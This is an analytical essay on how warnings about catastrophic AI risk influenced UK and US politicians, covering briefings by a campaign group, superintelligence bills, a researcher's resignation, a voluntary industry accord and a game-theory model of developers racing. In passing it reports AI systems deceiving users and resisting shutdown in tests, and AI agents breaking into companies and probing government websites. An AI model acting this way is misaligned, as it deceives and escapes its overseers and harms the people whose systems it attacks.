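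If officials respond to warnings about AI as participants did in the experiments, they may treat a survey's 10% estimate as a firm measurement and give too much weight to promises of economic growth. This is a guess, because the experiments were about development programmes.

Many officials also know little about AI. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Many said they felt unprepared to make decisions about AI. Support for regulation grew among Republican officials between the two surveys. The surveys are now old, and they measured what officials thought without a briefing.

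### Briefing Parliament

The fullest record of what happens after a briefing comes from ControlAI, a British campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with UK parliamentarians, has published two accounts. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) covers the period up to mid-May 2025. Her update, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of these, and the other 14 were for their staff alone. Of the sample, 42% were members of the House of Commons, 35% of the House of Lords, and 22% of the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

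García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the first 70 or so policymakers briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, and mainly used ChatGPT now and then for tasks such as drafting a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mostly on constituents' problems, so hardly any office has anyone with time to research AI. Several parliamentarians said that technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI. They welcomed a 45-minute briefing in which they could ask basic questions.

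ControlAI then asks them to support a short statement. Its supporters acknowledge that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chief executives have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. They agree that specialised AI brings benefits but that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and they call on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

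When ControlAI first showed this statement to some MPs and parliamentary staff, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". About one in three of the first 70 parliamentarians signed, and by February 2026 the statement had more than 100 supporters.

The prediction was wrong, but one signature would have been enough to refute it. ControlAI did not test a version without the word "extinction", so the word may have attracted signatures, put people off or made no difference. The statement also attributes the warning of extinction to prominent experts. Signatories only have to accept that experts have given this warning, which is a matter of record, while the danger they themselves assert is to security.

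### What the briefers say works

García Martínez's main advice is to begin with named experts. If she opens by saying that AI could cause extinction, the listener asks how, and she has to prove it without any scientific authority of her own. She instead shows policymakers the 2023 extinction statement and explains who some of the signatories are. She describes parliamentarians reading the list and remarking that even Bill Gates is on it. They then want to know why such people are worried, and she can begin to explain how AI works.

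The list gets their attention, but it can mislead. People notice Gates, for example, because he is famous, but he is not an AI researcher. Some parliamentarians suspect that the chief executives on the list are exaggerating to attract investment. García Martínez replies that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the risks and that some employees were prepared to give up millions of dollars in shares. This is a good answer because people who lose money by giving a warning are less likely to be giving it for profit, though they can still be mistaken.

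She also makes the familiar comparison between AI and other dangerous industries, citing bridges, medicines and aircraft. Parliamentarians usually understand this quickly, although they sometimes end up discussing bridges instead of AI. The comparison supports licensing better than a ban, because regulators do approve bridges and medicines. It supports a ban only if nobody can show that a superintelligence is safe, which ControlAI believes and a sceptic would dispute.

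Test results help with listeners who find AI unimpressive. One staff member told García Martínez that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. She shows people like this a short video from Apollo Research about its experiments testing whether leading models can scheme. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that AI systems can deceive their users or resist being switched off without an engineer having programmed them to do so. She jokes that a robot doing a backflip gives people a better sense of what is coming than any polished speech. If that's true, the backflip is another example of persuasion without much evidence, since it shows progress in robotics but almost nothing about whether people can control AI.

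García Martínez also learned from a parliamentarian who interrupted her to ask what to do about the problem, apart from going home worried. She now mentions practical steps much earlier in the meeting, which fits the research on fear appeals. A parliamentarian can sign a statement, put a question to a minister or propose an amendment.

Some listeners resisted the argument because of a belief they hadn't stated, and a briefer who doesn't discover such a belief may spend the whole meeting answering the wrong objection. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk, because that is a board's job. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm. Most people see that they don't, although a sceptic could fairly answer that an imperfect safeguard can still be useful. Other listeners thought that an AI system would have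 to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers.

She had expected large differences between parties but found that other things mattered more, such as whether a politician had studied computer science or worked on environmental problems that also need countries to cooperate.

All of this is an experienced briefer's judgement and has not been tested. García Martínez recommends keeping about 80% of a pitch the same and experimenting with the rest. That is sensible for a campaigner, but if most listeners hear the same main arguments, we can't tell from their reactions which argument persuaded them. A parliamentarian who signs after hearing about Hinton, bridges and scheming models may have done so because they liked the briefer.

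### How good is the record?

García Martínez reports on her own work and has no comparison group of parliamentarians who asked for a briefing and didn't get one. The people she met had also chosen to spend 45 minutes hearing about the dangers of AI, so it would be a mistake to expect a third of Parliament to sign.

The only detailed outside assessment isn't independent either. lgonza, who wrote it with a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum, belongs to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also had a chance to comment on the draft. The authors disclose this and published figures that others can check.

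ControlAI had reportedly gained 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Of these, 93 were in the Westminster Parliament, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 47 MPs, or 7% of the Commons, had signed. Among politicians who weren't already supporters when they met ControlAI, 48.5% signed.

That success rate is well above the original one in three. If both figures count the same thing and all 160 meetings were with different politicians, about 60% of those ControlAI met after May 2025 must have signed. The briefers may have become more persuasive, or signing may have felt safer once colleagues had done it. García Martínez adds that deepfakes and rapid progress in AI made the subject harder to ignore. Supporters had also begun introducing her to other parliamentarians, and people tend to introduce colleagues they expect to be sympathetic.

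Some signatories signed without a briefing or before theirs began. On the same assumption, briefings with a 48.5% success rate account for only about 78 of the 125 signatures. lgonza credits emails from constituents with only five to ten of the rest, and many of the others presumably followed their colleagues. This supports García Martínez's account, in which the first ten supporters were the hardest to find and the campaign began to spread by itself after 40 or 50. It also makes the total weaker evidence that the arguments are good, because people who follow their colleagues add little independent judgment, as do experts who repeat one another.

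The published totals only partly support her 2026 statement that the message was spreading "faster and faster". In the first eight months, one-third of 70 parliamentarians, or about 23, became supporters, which is about three a month. Over the next nine months the total rose to more than 100, or eight or nine a month. It then took about three more months to reach 125, at no more than about eight a month, and Fortune (2026) still gave the number as "more than 125" at the end of July.

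lgonza compared ControlAI's speed with that of eight other British campaigns and ranked it at or near the top. That ranking depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures as well as MPs. The table uses lgonza's figures for MPs alone.

| Campaign | MPs | Period | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Ask (a climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 10–20 |
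| People's Pledge (an EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 | 3–5 |
| Zero Hour (a climate and nature bill) | 192 | 5.5 years | 2.9 | 1–2 |
| ControlAI | about 47 | 16 months | 2.9 | 3 |

ControlAI recruited MPs at about the same speed as Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. ControlAI was slightly slower if we count from September 2024, when García Martínez says the briefings began, instead of December, the date lgonza uses.

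ControlAI did have a harder job than the Big Ask or the People's Pledge. Most people already knew about climate change and the European Union when those campaigns began, and 61% of the public supported a referendum before the People's Pledge started. The Big Ask counted signatures on an early day motion, which commits an MP to very little. ControlAI's result is good for three people with no contacts in Parliament and an unfamiliar subject. But the speed of collecting signatures can't establish lgonza's conclusion that funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction.

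Signing a statement carries some political risk, because journalists and constituents can ask the politician about it. That risk is smaller when a hundred colleagues have also signed and the statement asks the government to keep a promise it has already made. Signing also doesn't commit the politician to any particular law.

Most signatories don't decide government policy either. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. Ministers therefore had far more opportunities to hear the industry's case than ControlAI's. The figures don't prove that lobbying shaped policy, because companies have many legitimate reasons to meet ministers.

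### From signatures to a bill

Campaigns like this can end in legislation. The Big Ask campaign began in 2005, and Britain's Climate Change Act became law in 2008. ControlAI's supporters have taken several steps that usually come before a law.

In December 2025 MPs discussed AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they can't vote on the subject (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety*, 2025). The House of Lords held two debates the following month. Lord Hunt opened the one on an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its support, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament.

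ControlAI deserves only part of the credit. PauseAI UK (2026), another campaign group, told Parliament that it had helped organise the December debate and had coordinated a letter on AI safety signed by more than 60 politicians. Lord Fairfax based his question for the other Lords debate on a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, about AI systems that might escape human control.

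Ministers heard the argument and did not dismiss it, but it did not persuade them to support a measure. In a written answer in December, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the government accepted that it must take the possibility of superintelligence seriously and pointed to the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models. When peers asked about new laws, a minister replied that the government doesn't speculate about future legislation, as Westminster Brief records.

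In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill. It would have let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs backed it and that the government did not endorse it. That is far fewer than the roughly 47 MPs who had signed the statement by May, though ControlAI may not have asked all of them to back the amendment. A similar proposal followed in the Lords in September, and the government rejected the idea of a kill switch.

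Sobel went further on 8 September by introducing the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. The bill would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK, let the government monitor and restrict "precursors" (the resources needed to build it), and commit Britain to seeking an international ban. In an article for PoliticsHome before he introduced the bill, Sobel cited warnings from Nobel laureates, leading scientists and company chief executives. García Martínez opens her briefings with the same authorities, so at least one politician found the argument easy to repeat.

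According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, the bill defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can displace, evade or disable the human authorities responsible. This avoids having to measure intelligence, but it could include a system that is very good at hacking and mediocre at everything else. Someone must also judge what a system could do before it exists, which is why the controls on precursors matter so much.

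The UK government declined to support the bill but was still exploring narrower measures against threats to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the ban. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

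Supporting an outright ban is a bigger commitment than supporting the original statement, so the 70 names on the letter suggest that some support had become firmer. But the letter came after a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies, and some signatories may have been reacting to those break-ins.

The government refused despite knowing about the risk. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the day before Sobel introduced his bill, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) told Parliament about several cases in which AI agents had taken serious actions that their operators did not intend. The AI Security Institute itself was among the organisations that reported such incidents. Narayan also wanted Britain to gain the economic benefits of AI. A minister can believe the warnings and still think that a ban in one country would give up those benefits without making anyone much safer.

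The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was scheduled for 13 November 2026. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, and according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, this one was not expected to go much further. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reported that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, would use a separate debate on 19 November to ask for binding rules and limits on "runaway machine intelligence". It was the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the main Commons chamber.

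A cross-party committee of MPs had made a different argument the day before. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that Britain will gain the full benefits of AI only if people trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. After taking evidence from developers and former employees, the committee found that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the committee wants a regulator with legal powers to check safety claims, pause dangerous training and block releases. An MP can support all of this for the sake of economic growth without believing that AI could cause extinction.

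### What moved the prime minister

Burnham had shown little interest in AI when he took office in July, but on 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that it was at a tipping point and could start to cause significant harm. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

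Shortly before Burnham spoke, a cyberattack, which he said had used AI tools, forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline. The AI Security Institute had also sent him a letter, which he read from at the hearing. It said that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though the institute remained highly uncertain. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thinks it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised". The two came so close together that nobody can tell how much effect either would have had alone. The attack is also poor evidence that people could lose control of AI, the institute's main worry, because criminals can use AI tools that remain entirely under their control.

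Burnham also mentioned a slower influence. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he admitted he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet. He praised Narayan for greatly improving everyone's understanding within a few months. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by February 2026, before Burnham arrived, but it may have influenced him indirectly by making the subject more prominent in Parliament.

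The institute and Narayan had advantages over campaigners. They work for the government, they have no campaign to promote, and Burnham could question them again the next day. A prime minister may also find it easier to act on a warning from his own experts, because he will have to explain himself if he ignores it and something goes wrong.

He still did not adopt ControlAI's policy. He wants people to stay in control of AI systems, developers to report risks and incidents, independent experts to check their work, and the public to benefit. He asked companies to be open and offered them the institute's help with testing. The select committee would require much of this, and Sobel's bill would ban the most dangerous systems.

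## What moved governments between 2023 and 2026?

Burnham changed his position soon after a cyberattack and a letter from his own experts, which came so close together that their effects can't be separated. Comparing several political events gives a better chance of distinguishing the effect of warnings from that of incidents, because some events followed a prominent warning and others followed an incident. Most of the events below are American because most of the leading AI companies are.

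| Period | Warning | Recent incident | Official response | Binding rule for developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Pause letter (March), extinction statement (May) | None, but ChatGPT was new | US executive order (October), Bletchley summit (November) | Yes, a duty to report safety tests to the US government, until January 2025 |
| 2024 | Leading researchers backed California's SB 1047 | None | Legislature passed it, governor vetoed it | No |
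| February 2025 | International scientific report on AI safety (January) | None | Paris summit turned from safety to opportunity | No |
| September 2025 | Report from the governor's own expert group (June) | None | California passed SB 53 | Yes, in California |
| June 2026 | Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model | None publicly known | US executive order, then a voluntary security review | No |
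| July 2026 | None as prominent | OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face | Two bills in the House of Representatives | No |
| September 2026 | Coxon and Hubinger, then Amodei's essay | Hugging Face, two months earlier | Calls for action in Congress, voluntary White House accord | No |

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021. After ChatGPT came out, negotiators added duties for the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, and these began to apply in August 2025. Legislators found it easier to add these duties to a bill already under negotiation than to start a new bill in response to a warning.

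### Famous names and no incident

The pause letter called for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Geoffrey Hinton signed the extinction statement in May 2023, the same month he left Google. No leading company paused, but governments responded within months.

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* in October 2023. Its opening lists more immediate dangers such as fraud, discrimination, lost jobs and threats to national security. The order also required developers to report safety tests of their largest models, and its definition of a risky model included one that could evade human control through deception. The order therefore included the argument about losing control as one concern among many.

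Two days later, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England acknowledging that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, whether intended or not. The declaration created no enforceable duties.

The events of 2023 suggest that famous experts can put catastrophic AI risk on governments' agendas without an incident happening first. But ChatGPT is a competing explanation, since it would have made AI a political subject even without warnings of extinction. The response was also easy to undo. President Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he took office in January 2025, ending its reporting requirement after less than 15 months.

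### Two California bills and a summit

California provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator, proposed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who didn't comply. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people would use them.

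Exactly a year later, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down, and it imposes no general duty on them to prevent disasters.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. The two bills had the same author and the same main argument about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 required much less of companies. This suggests that how much a law requires of companies matters more than how alarming the case for it is. But Newsom's expert group had also recommended more transparency by then, and a new president had turned against federal regulation, which gave California more reason to act alone. Newsom may also have thought SB 53 was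 the better law.

The change in Washington was obvious at the Paris summit in February 2025. Less than two weeks earlier, an international panel led by Bengio had published a long report on the dangers of advanced AI. But the organisers had replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's name, and Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. Governments' interest in safety fell while the evidence was growing, which suggests they weren't mainly responding to the argument.

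### The summer of 2026

The Trump administration began to pay more attention to the most capable models before the attack on Hugging Face. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order meant to promote innovation and reduce burdensome regulation, but also to protect government and private computer systems from attack, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). At the time, Anthropic was letting only a small group of trusted partners use Mythos (Fortune, 2026). The leading companies praised the order, and a voluntary security review for advanced models followed in early August.

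In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, where developers share models and code. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reproduces a list of federal bills from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Two of the bills reached the House on 23 July, each with sponsors from both parties. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to suspend or shut down advanced systems. The Frontier Act would require audits and let the commerce secretary halt any company work that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

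The Frontier Act may already have been in preparation before the attack, although these dates make it look like a quick response. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates it to June, which would put it before the attack. PolitiFact cites the congressional record, so its date is probably right for the formal introduction, but sponsors rarely write a bill that long in a week or so.

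### Coxon resigns

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September he announced his resignation on X and wrote that AI's developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all" by 2030. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the post drew more than 125 million views.

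Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares to say this. Employees must stay six months before they own any, and he left after four. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* contrasts this with researchers who resigned over safety after years in the job, when they already owned their shares. Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, so a warning that led to strict regulation could also cost him money there.

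His evidence was mostly about what other insiders believed. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat a rival, but he expected competition to make companies cut corners. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, endorsed the warning and gave his estimate of more than 10%. In the same post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he said that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about a superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems could improve themselves. Neither post explained why such a system would turn on people, so readers unfamiliar with instrumental convergence would have learned that insiders were frightened but little about why.

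### Congress reacts

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Most were Democrats, but some Republicans joined them. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida wanted a special session on AI. Josh Hawley of Missouri told OpenAI that his Senate subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face attack. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the danger "scary stuff" on television and said he hoped to pass a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

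Cruz also shared posts asking whether Coxon was coordinating with nonprofits that warn about AI and donate to liberal causes, as did David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI. A Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times, *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, reports that Coxon said the decision was his own. His willingness to lose money protected him from the charge that he was promoting his employer's product, but critics could still accuse him of working for a political cause.

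One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously to Solender, thought Coxon was wrong and said people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The Bovens–Hartmann model predicts this loss of credibility when a listener starts out thinking catastrophe is very unlikely. The lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI because it would save other members from having to learn about the subject.

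Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that emergency regulation would make the US lose the race to China (The Straits Times, *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*). The House had four working days left before the November elections, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, described the window to act before then as "essentially shut".

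A member like Ruth Dalby could therefore call for action that week with almost no effort or political risk. She could post on X in ten minutes, and there was no prospect of a vote that would make her choose between AI companies and frightened voters.

### The White House accord

Two weeks after the "hoax" post, Trump invited technology executives to the White House. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with him, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes much of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also promises to bring in an independent auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the process.

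The accord is not legally enforceable. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the heads of Microsoft and several other companies attended without signing. Signatories promise to fix any problems they find, but the accord doesn't specify how safe a model has to be before its release. The text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

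Trump had dismissed the danger before he acted. But Amodei's call for a slowdown had won support from rival chief executives, and OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had also probed government websites. Either could have made it awkward for Trump to do nothing. An accord that companies could accept was an easy response for a president who opposed regulation. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

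The accord has since become a little more specific, which at least gives the public deadlines to hold companies to. In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and on 3 December its members met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by that date.

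### After the elections

In November 2026, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They take control in January 2027. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll combined the two subjects, so it doesn't show how many of these voters were worried about extinction. Data centres are unpopular for other reasons, including their effect on electricity bills, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them.

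Congress has moved faster on data centres than on rogue AI. Johnson, who wouldn't hurry a law on AI safety, planned a September vote on a narrow data-centre bill. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the cost of powering data centres.

No federal AI safety bill had become law by 4 December. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus that plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents and help write bills. The Democrat Lori Trahan has revised the Frontier Act so that states could keep their own stricter laws, but her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a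 special committee on AI because it would take over part of their work.

Passing a bill will still be difficult in January. Even if every Democrat supported it, it would need four Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts that hearings and document requests will come first, and says a comprehensive law may still not pass unless there is a major AI incident.

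New York passed the RAISE Act, its own law on the most capable models, in December 2025. Congress is now less likely to override state laws like this, because most Democratic proposals would treat federal rules as a minimum. Democrats also gained full control of six more state governments in November, so Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won a seat in the House.

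### Limits on chips

Congress has come much closer to passing a different set of AI rules. In early December its leaders agreed that the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, would include three bills restricting exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed.

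The argument for these bills is that the US should keep advanced technology from China, which lawmakers had long accepted. A House committee backed an earlier version of one of the bills by 42 votes to 2 in January (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). But in 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from that year's defence bill.

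The biggest change since January was that Nvidia, the most powerful opponent of the chip bills, became much less persuasive, for reasons unrelated to whether anyone can control AI. Congress already had a bill heading for a vote that could carry the chip bills.

### Four explanations

The content of the argument for AI catastrophic risk can't by itself explain why Congress became alarmed in September 2026 and not a year earlier. The core argument was already public in 2023, as were the names of many experts who accepted it. If governments were responding to the argument alone, they should have done so when it appeared or improved. Arguments can take years to spread, but that would produce a gradual rise in concern. Official interest instead rose in 2023, fell in early 2025 and then jumped.

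The argument has had more influence on what lawmakers propose. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence, a step that one hacked company would not call for by itself. One criterion in their definition of superintelligence is the ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. This is a standard example of instrumental convergence, and it probably would not be in the bill if people had not spent years making the argument.

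The messenger explains the timing of the jump much better, since the calls for action began almost as soon as Coxon posted. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the Wall Street Journal that it was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. They'd had earlier opportunities. Bengio and Stuart Russell testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, and the following year Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, prepared to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth so that he could criticise the company. Congress reacted far less to Kokotajlo than to Coxon.

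The difference suggests that even a messenger who makes a sacrifice also needs favorable circumstances. Kokotajlo had no recent attack to point to. Coxon also had public backing from current Anthropic employees, and his post happened to come in an eventful week. According to RMF24's Polish report *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, OpenAI announced on the same day that a model had solved a famous mathematical problem. Two days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention. Pachocki was far more senior, but Coxon's post set off the reaction, perhaps because Coxon had resigned, because he said "kill us all", or because Pachocki had already prepared people for it.

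If the incident was what moved lawmakers, they should have started work in July on measures against rogue agents, and to a large extent they did. None of the five federal proposals on PolitiFact's list clearly began with Coxon. Two were introduced in July, and Sanders and Casar announced a third on 3 September. The fourth, announced the day after Coxon's post, cites the Hugging Face attack, and the fifth revives a bill from 2023. Two Democrats had also discussed the idea of a special House committee with their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, the week before Coxon resigned.

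Yet Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal did not write to OpenAI about the attack until 9 September, the day after Coxon's post. Congress was still in its summer recess when they wrote, so the recess doesn't explain the delay. Detailed reports on the attack came out only in late August, which may explain part of it. Most likely, the attack gave lawmakers something to investigate, and Coxon's post prompted them to do it that week. Coxon thought "warning shots" like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more feasible.

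Interests predict who will resist and what kind of measure will survive. They fit the veto of SB 1047, the signing of the milder SB 53, and a non-binding accord. They explain little about timing, because AI companies had as much to lose from strict rules in August as in September. Interests can also favour regulation. Many Democrats promised to deal with AI in 2027, once they had won the elections, and politicians can gain from an issue that more than half of voters say affected their choice.

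When someone cites China to argue against AI rules, it is hard to tell whether they are sincere or protecting an interest. Johnson might believe that rules would make America lose the AI race, or he might be protecting an industry that is good for the economy and his party. One test is whether he also supports measures that would slow China at American companies' expense. He has backed the chip restrictions, so his position is at least consistent. Trump's motives are harder to judge, because he has opposed selling China the most advanced chips, but his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell it somewhat older ones.

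The attack and Coxon's warning best explain when American politicians became alarmed, and interests best explain why so little of what followed was binding. That judgement rests on a handful of events, and explanations chosen afterwards can make almost any sequence of events look inevitable. Another resignation in which someone gave up a lot, at a time when no AI system had recently attacked anyone, would probably be the best test of whether the attack or the warning mattered more. If Congress reacted as strongly as it did in September 2026, we should attribute more of the earlier alarm to Coxon as the messenger.

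## Does being convinced of the risk lead rivals to coordinate?

A developer that slows down because it takes the danger seriously may lose its lead without making anyone safer if its rivals don't slow down too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when a shared belief in the danger is enough to end a race.

### A race between two developers

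Suppose two AI developers, Alder and Birch, each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gains 4 points. If both race, each gains 5, because they sell better products sooner. If only one races, it captures most of the market and gains 10, while the other gets nothing. But if either races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe in which each developer loses 100 points, so each developer's expected score falls by 100p.

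| | Birch slows | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder slows | 4 each | Alder −100p, Birch 10 − 100p |
| Alder races | Alder 10 − 100p, Birch −100p | 5 − 100p each |

If Birch races, the danger is there whether or not Alder races too, so Alder always does 5 points better by racing. If Birch slows, Alder gets 4 points by slowing and 10 − 100p by racing, so racing is better for Alder only if p is below 6%. If both race, each gets 5 − 100p, which is more than the 4 each gets if both slow only when p is below 1%.

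Below 1%, then, both developers race, and neither would want an agreement to stop.

Between 1% and 6%, Alder and Birch are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed. At 3%, each gets 4 points if both slow and 2 if both race. But Alder would get 7 points by racing while Birch slowed, and would lose 3 by slowing while Birch raced.

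Above 6%, the situation becomes an assurance game, in which each developer prefers to slow down if the other does and to race if the other races. At 10%, each developer gains 4 points if both slow down and loses 5 if both race. A developer that expects its rival to race will still race, because it would lose 10 points by slowing down alone.

Alder's choice in an assurance game depends on how confident it is in Birch. If Alder thinks Birch will slow down with probability q, slowing gives it an average of 4q − 100p(1 − q), and racing gives it 5 + 5q − 100p. Slowing is better when

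q > 5/(100p − 1)

At p = 7%, Alder has to be more than 83% confident that Birch will slow down. The threshold falls to about 56% at p = 10% and 26% at p = 20%.

An argument that raises both developers' estimates from 3% to 10% therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, where an agreement to slow down can hold without anyone enforcing it. But Alder can't learn from an argument about AI what Birch will do or how to check. The chief executives who have mentioned risks of 10–25% while developing AI at full speed may believe their own estimates. If their payoffs resemble Alder's and Birch's, they could keep racing because they expect the others to.

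### Which results depend on the numbers

The boundaries at 1% and 6% depend on invented payoffs. If a catastrophe subtracted 1,000 points instead of 100, the boundaries would fall to 0.1% and 0.6%. If a catastrophe also wiped out whatever the developers had earned, the confidence needed at p = 10% would drop from 56% to 47%.

Another result holds under most changes to the payoffs. As long as a single racer creates all of the danger, and racing alongside a rival is better than losing to it, two developers who each expect the other to race will both race, however large p is.

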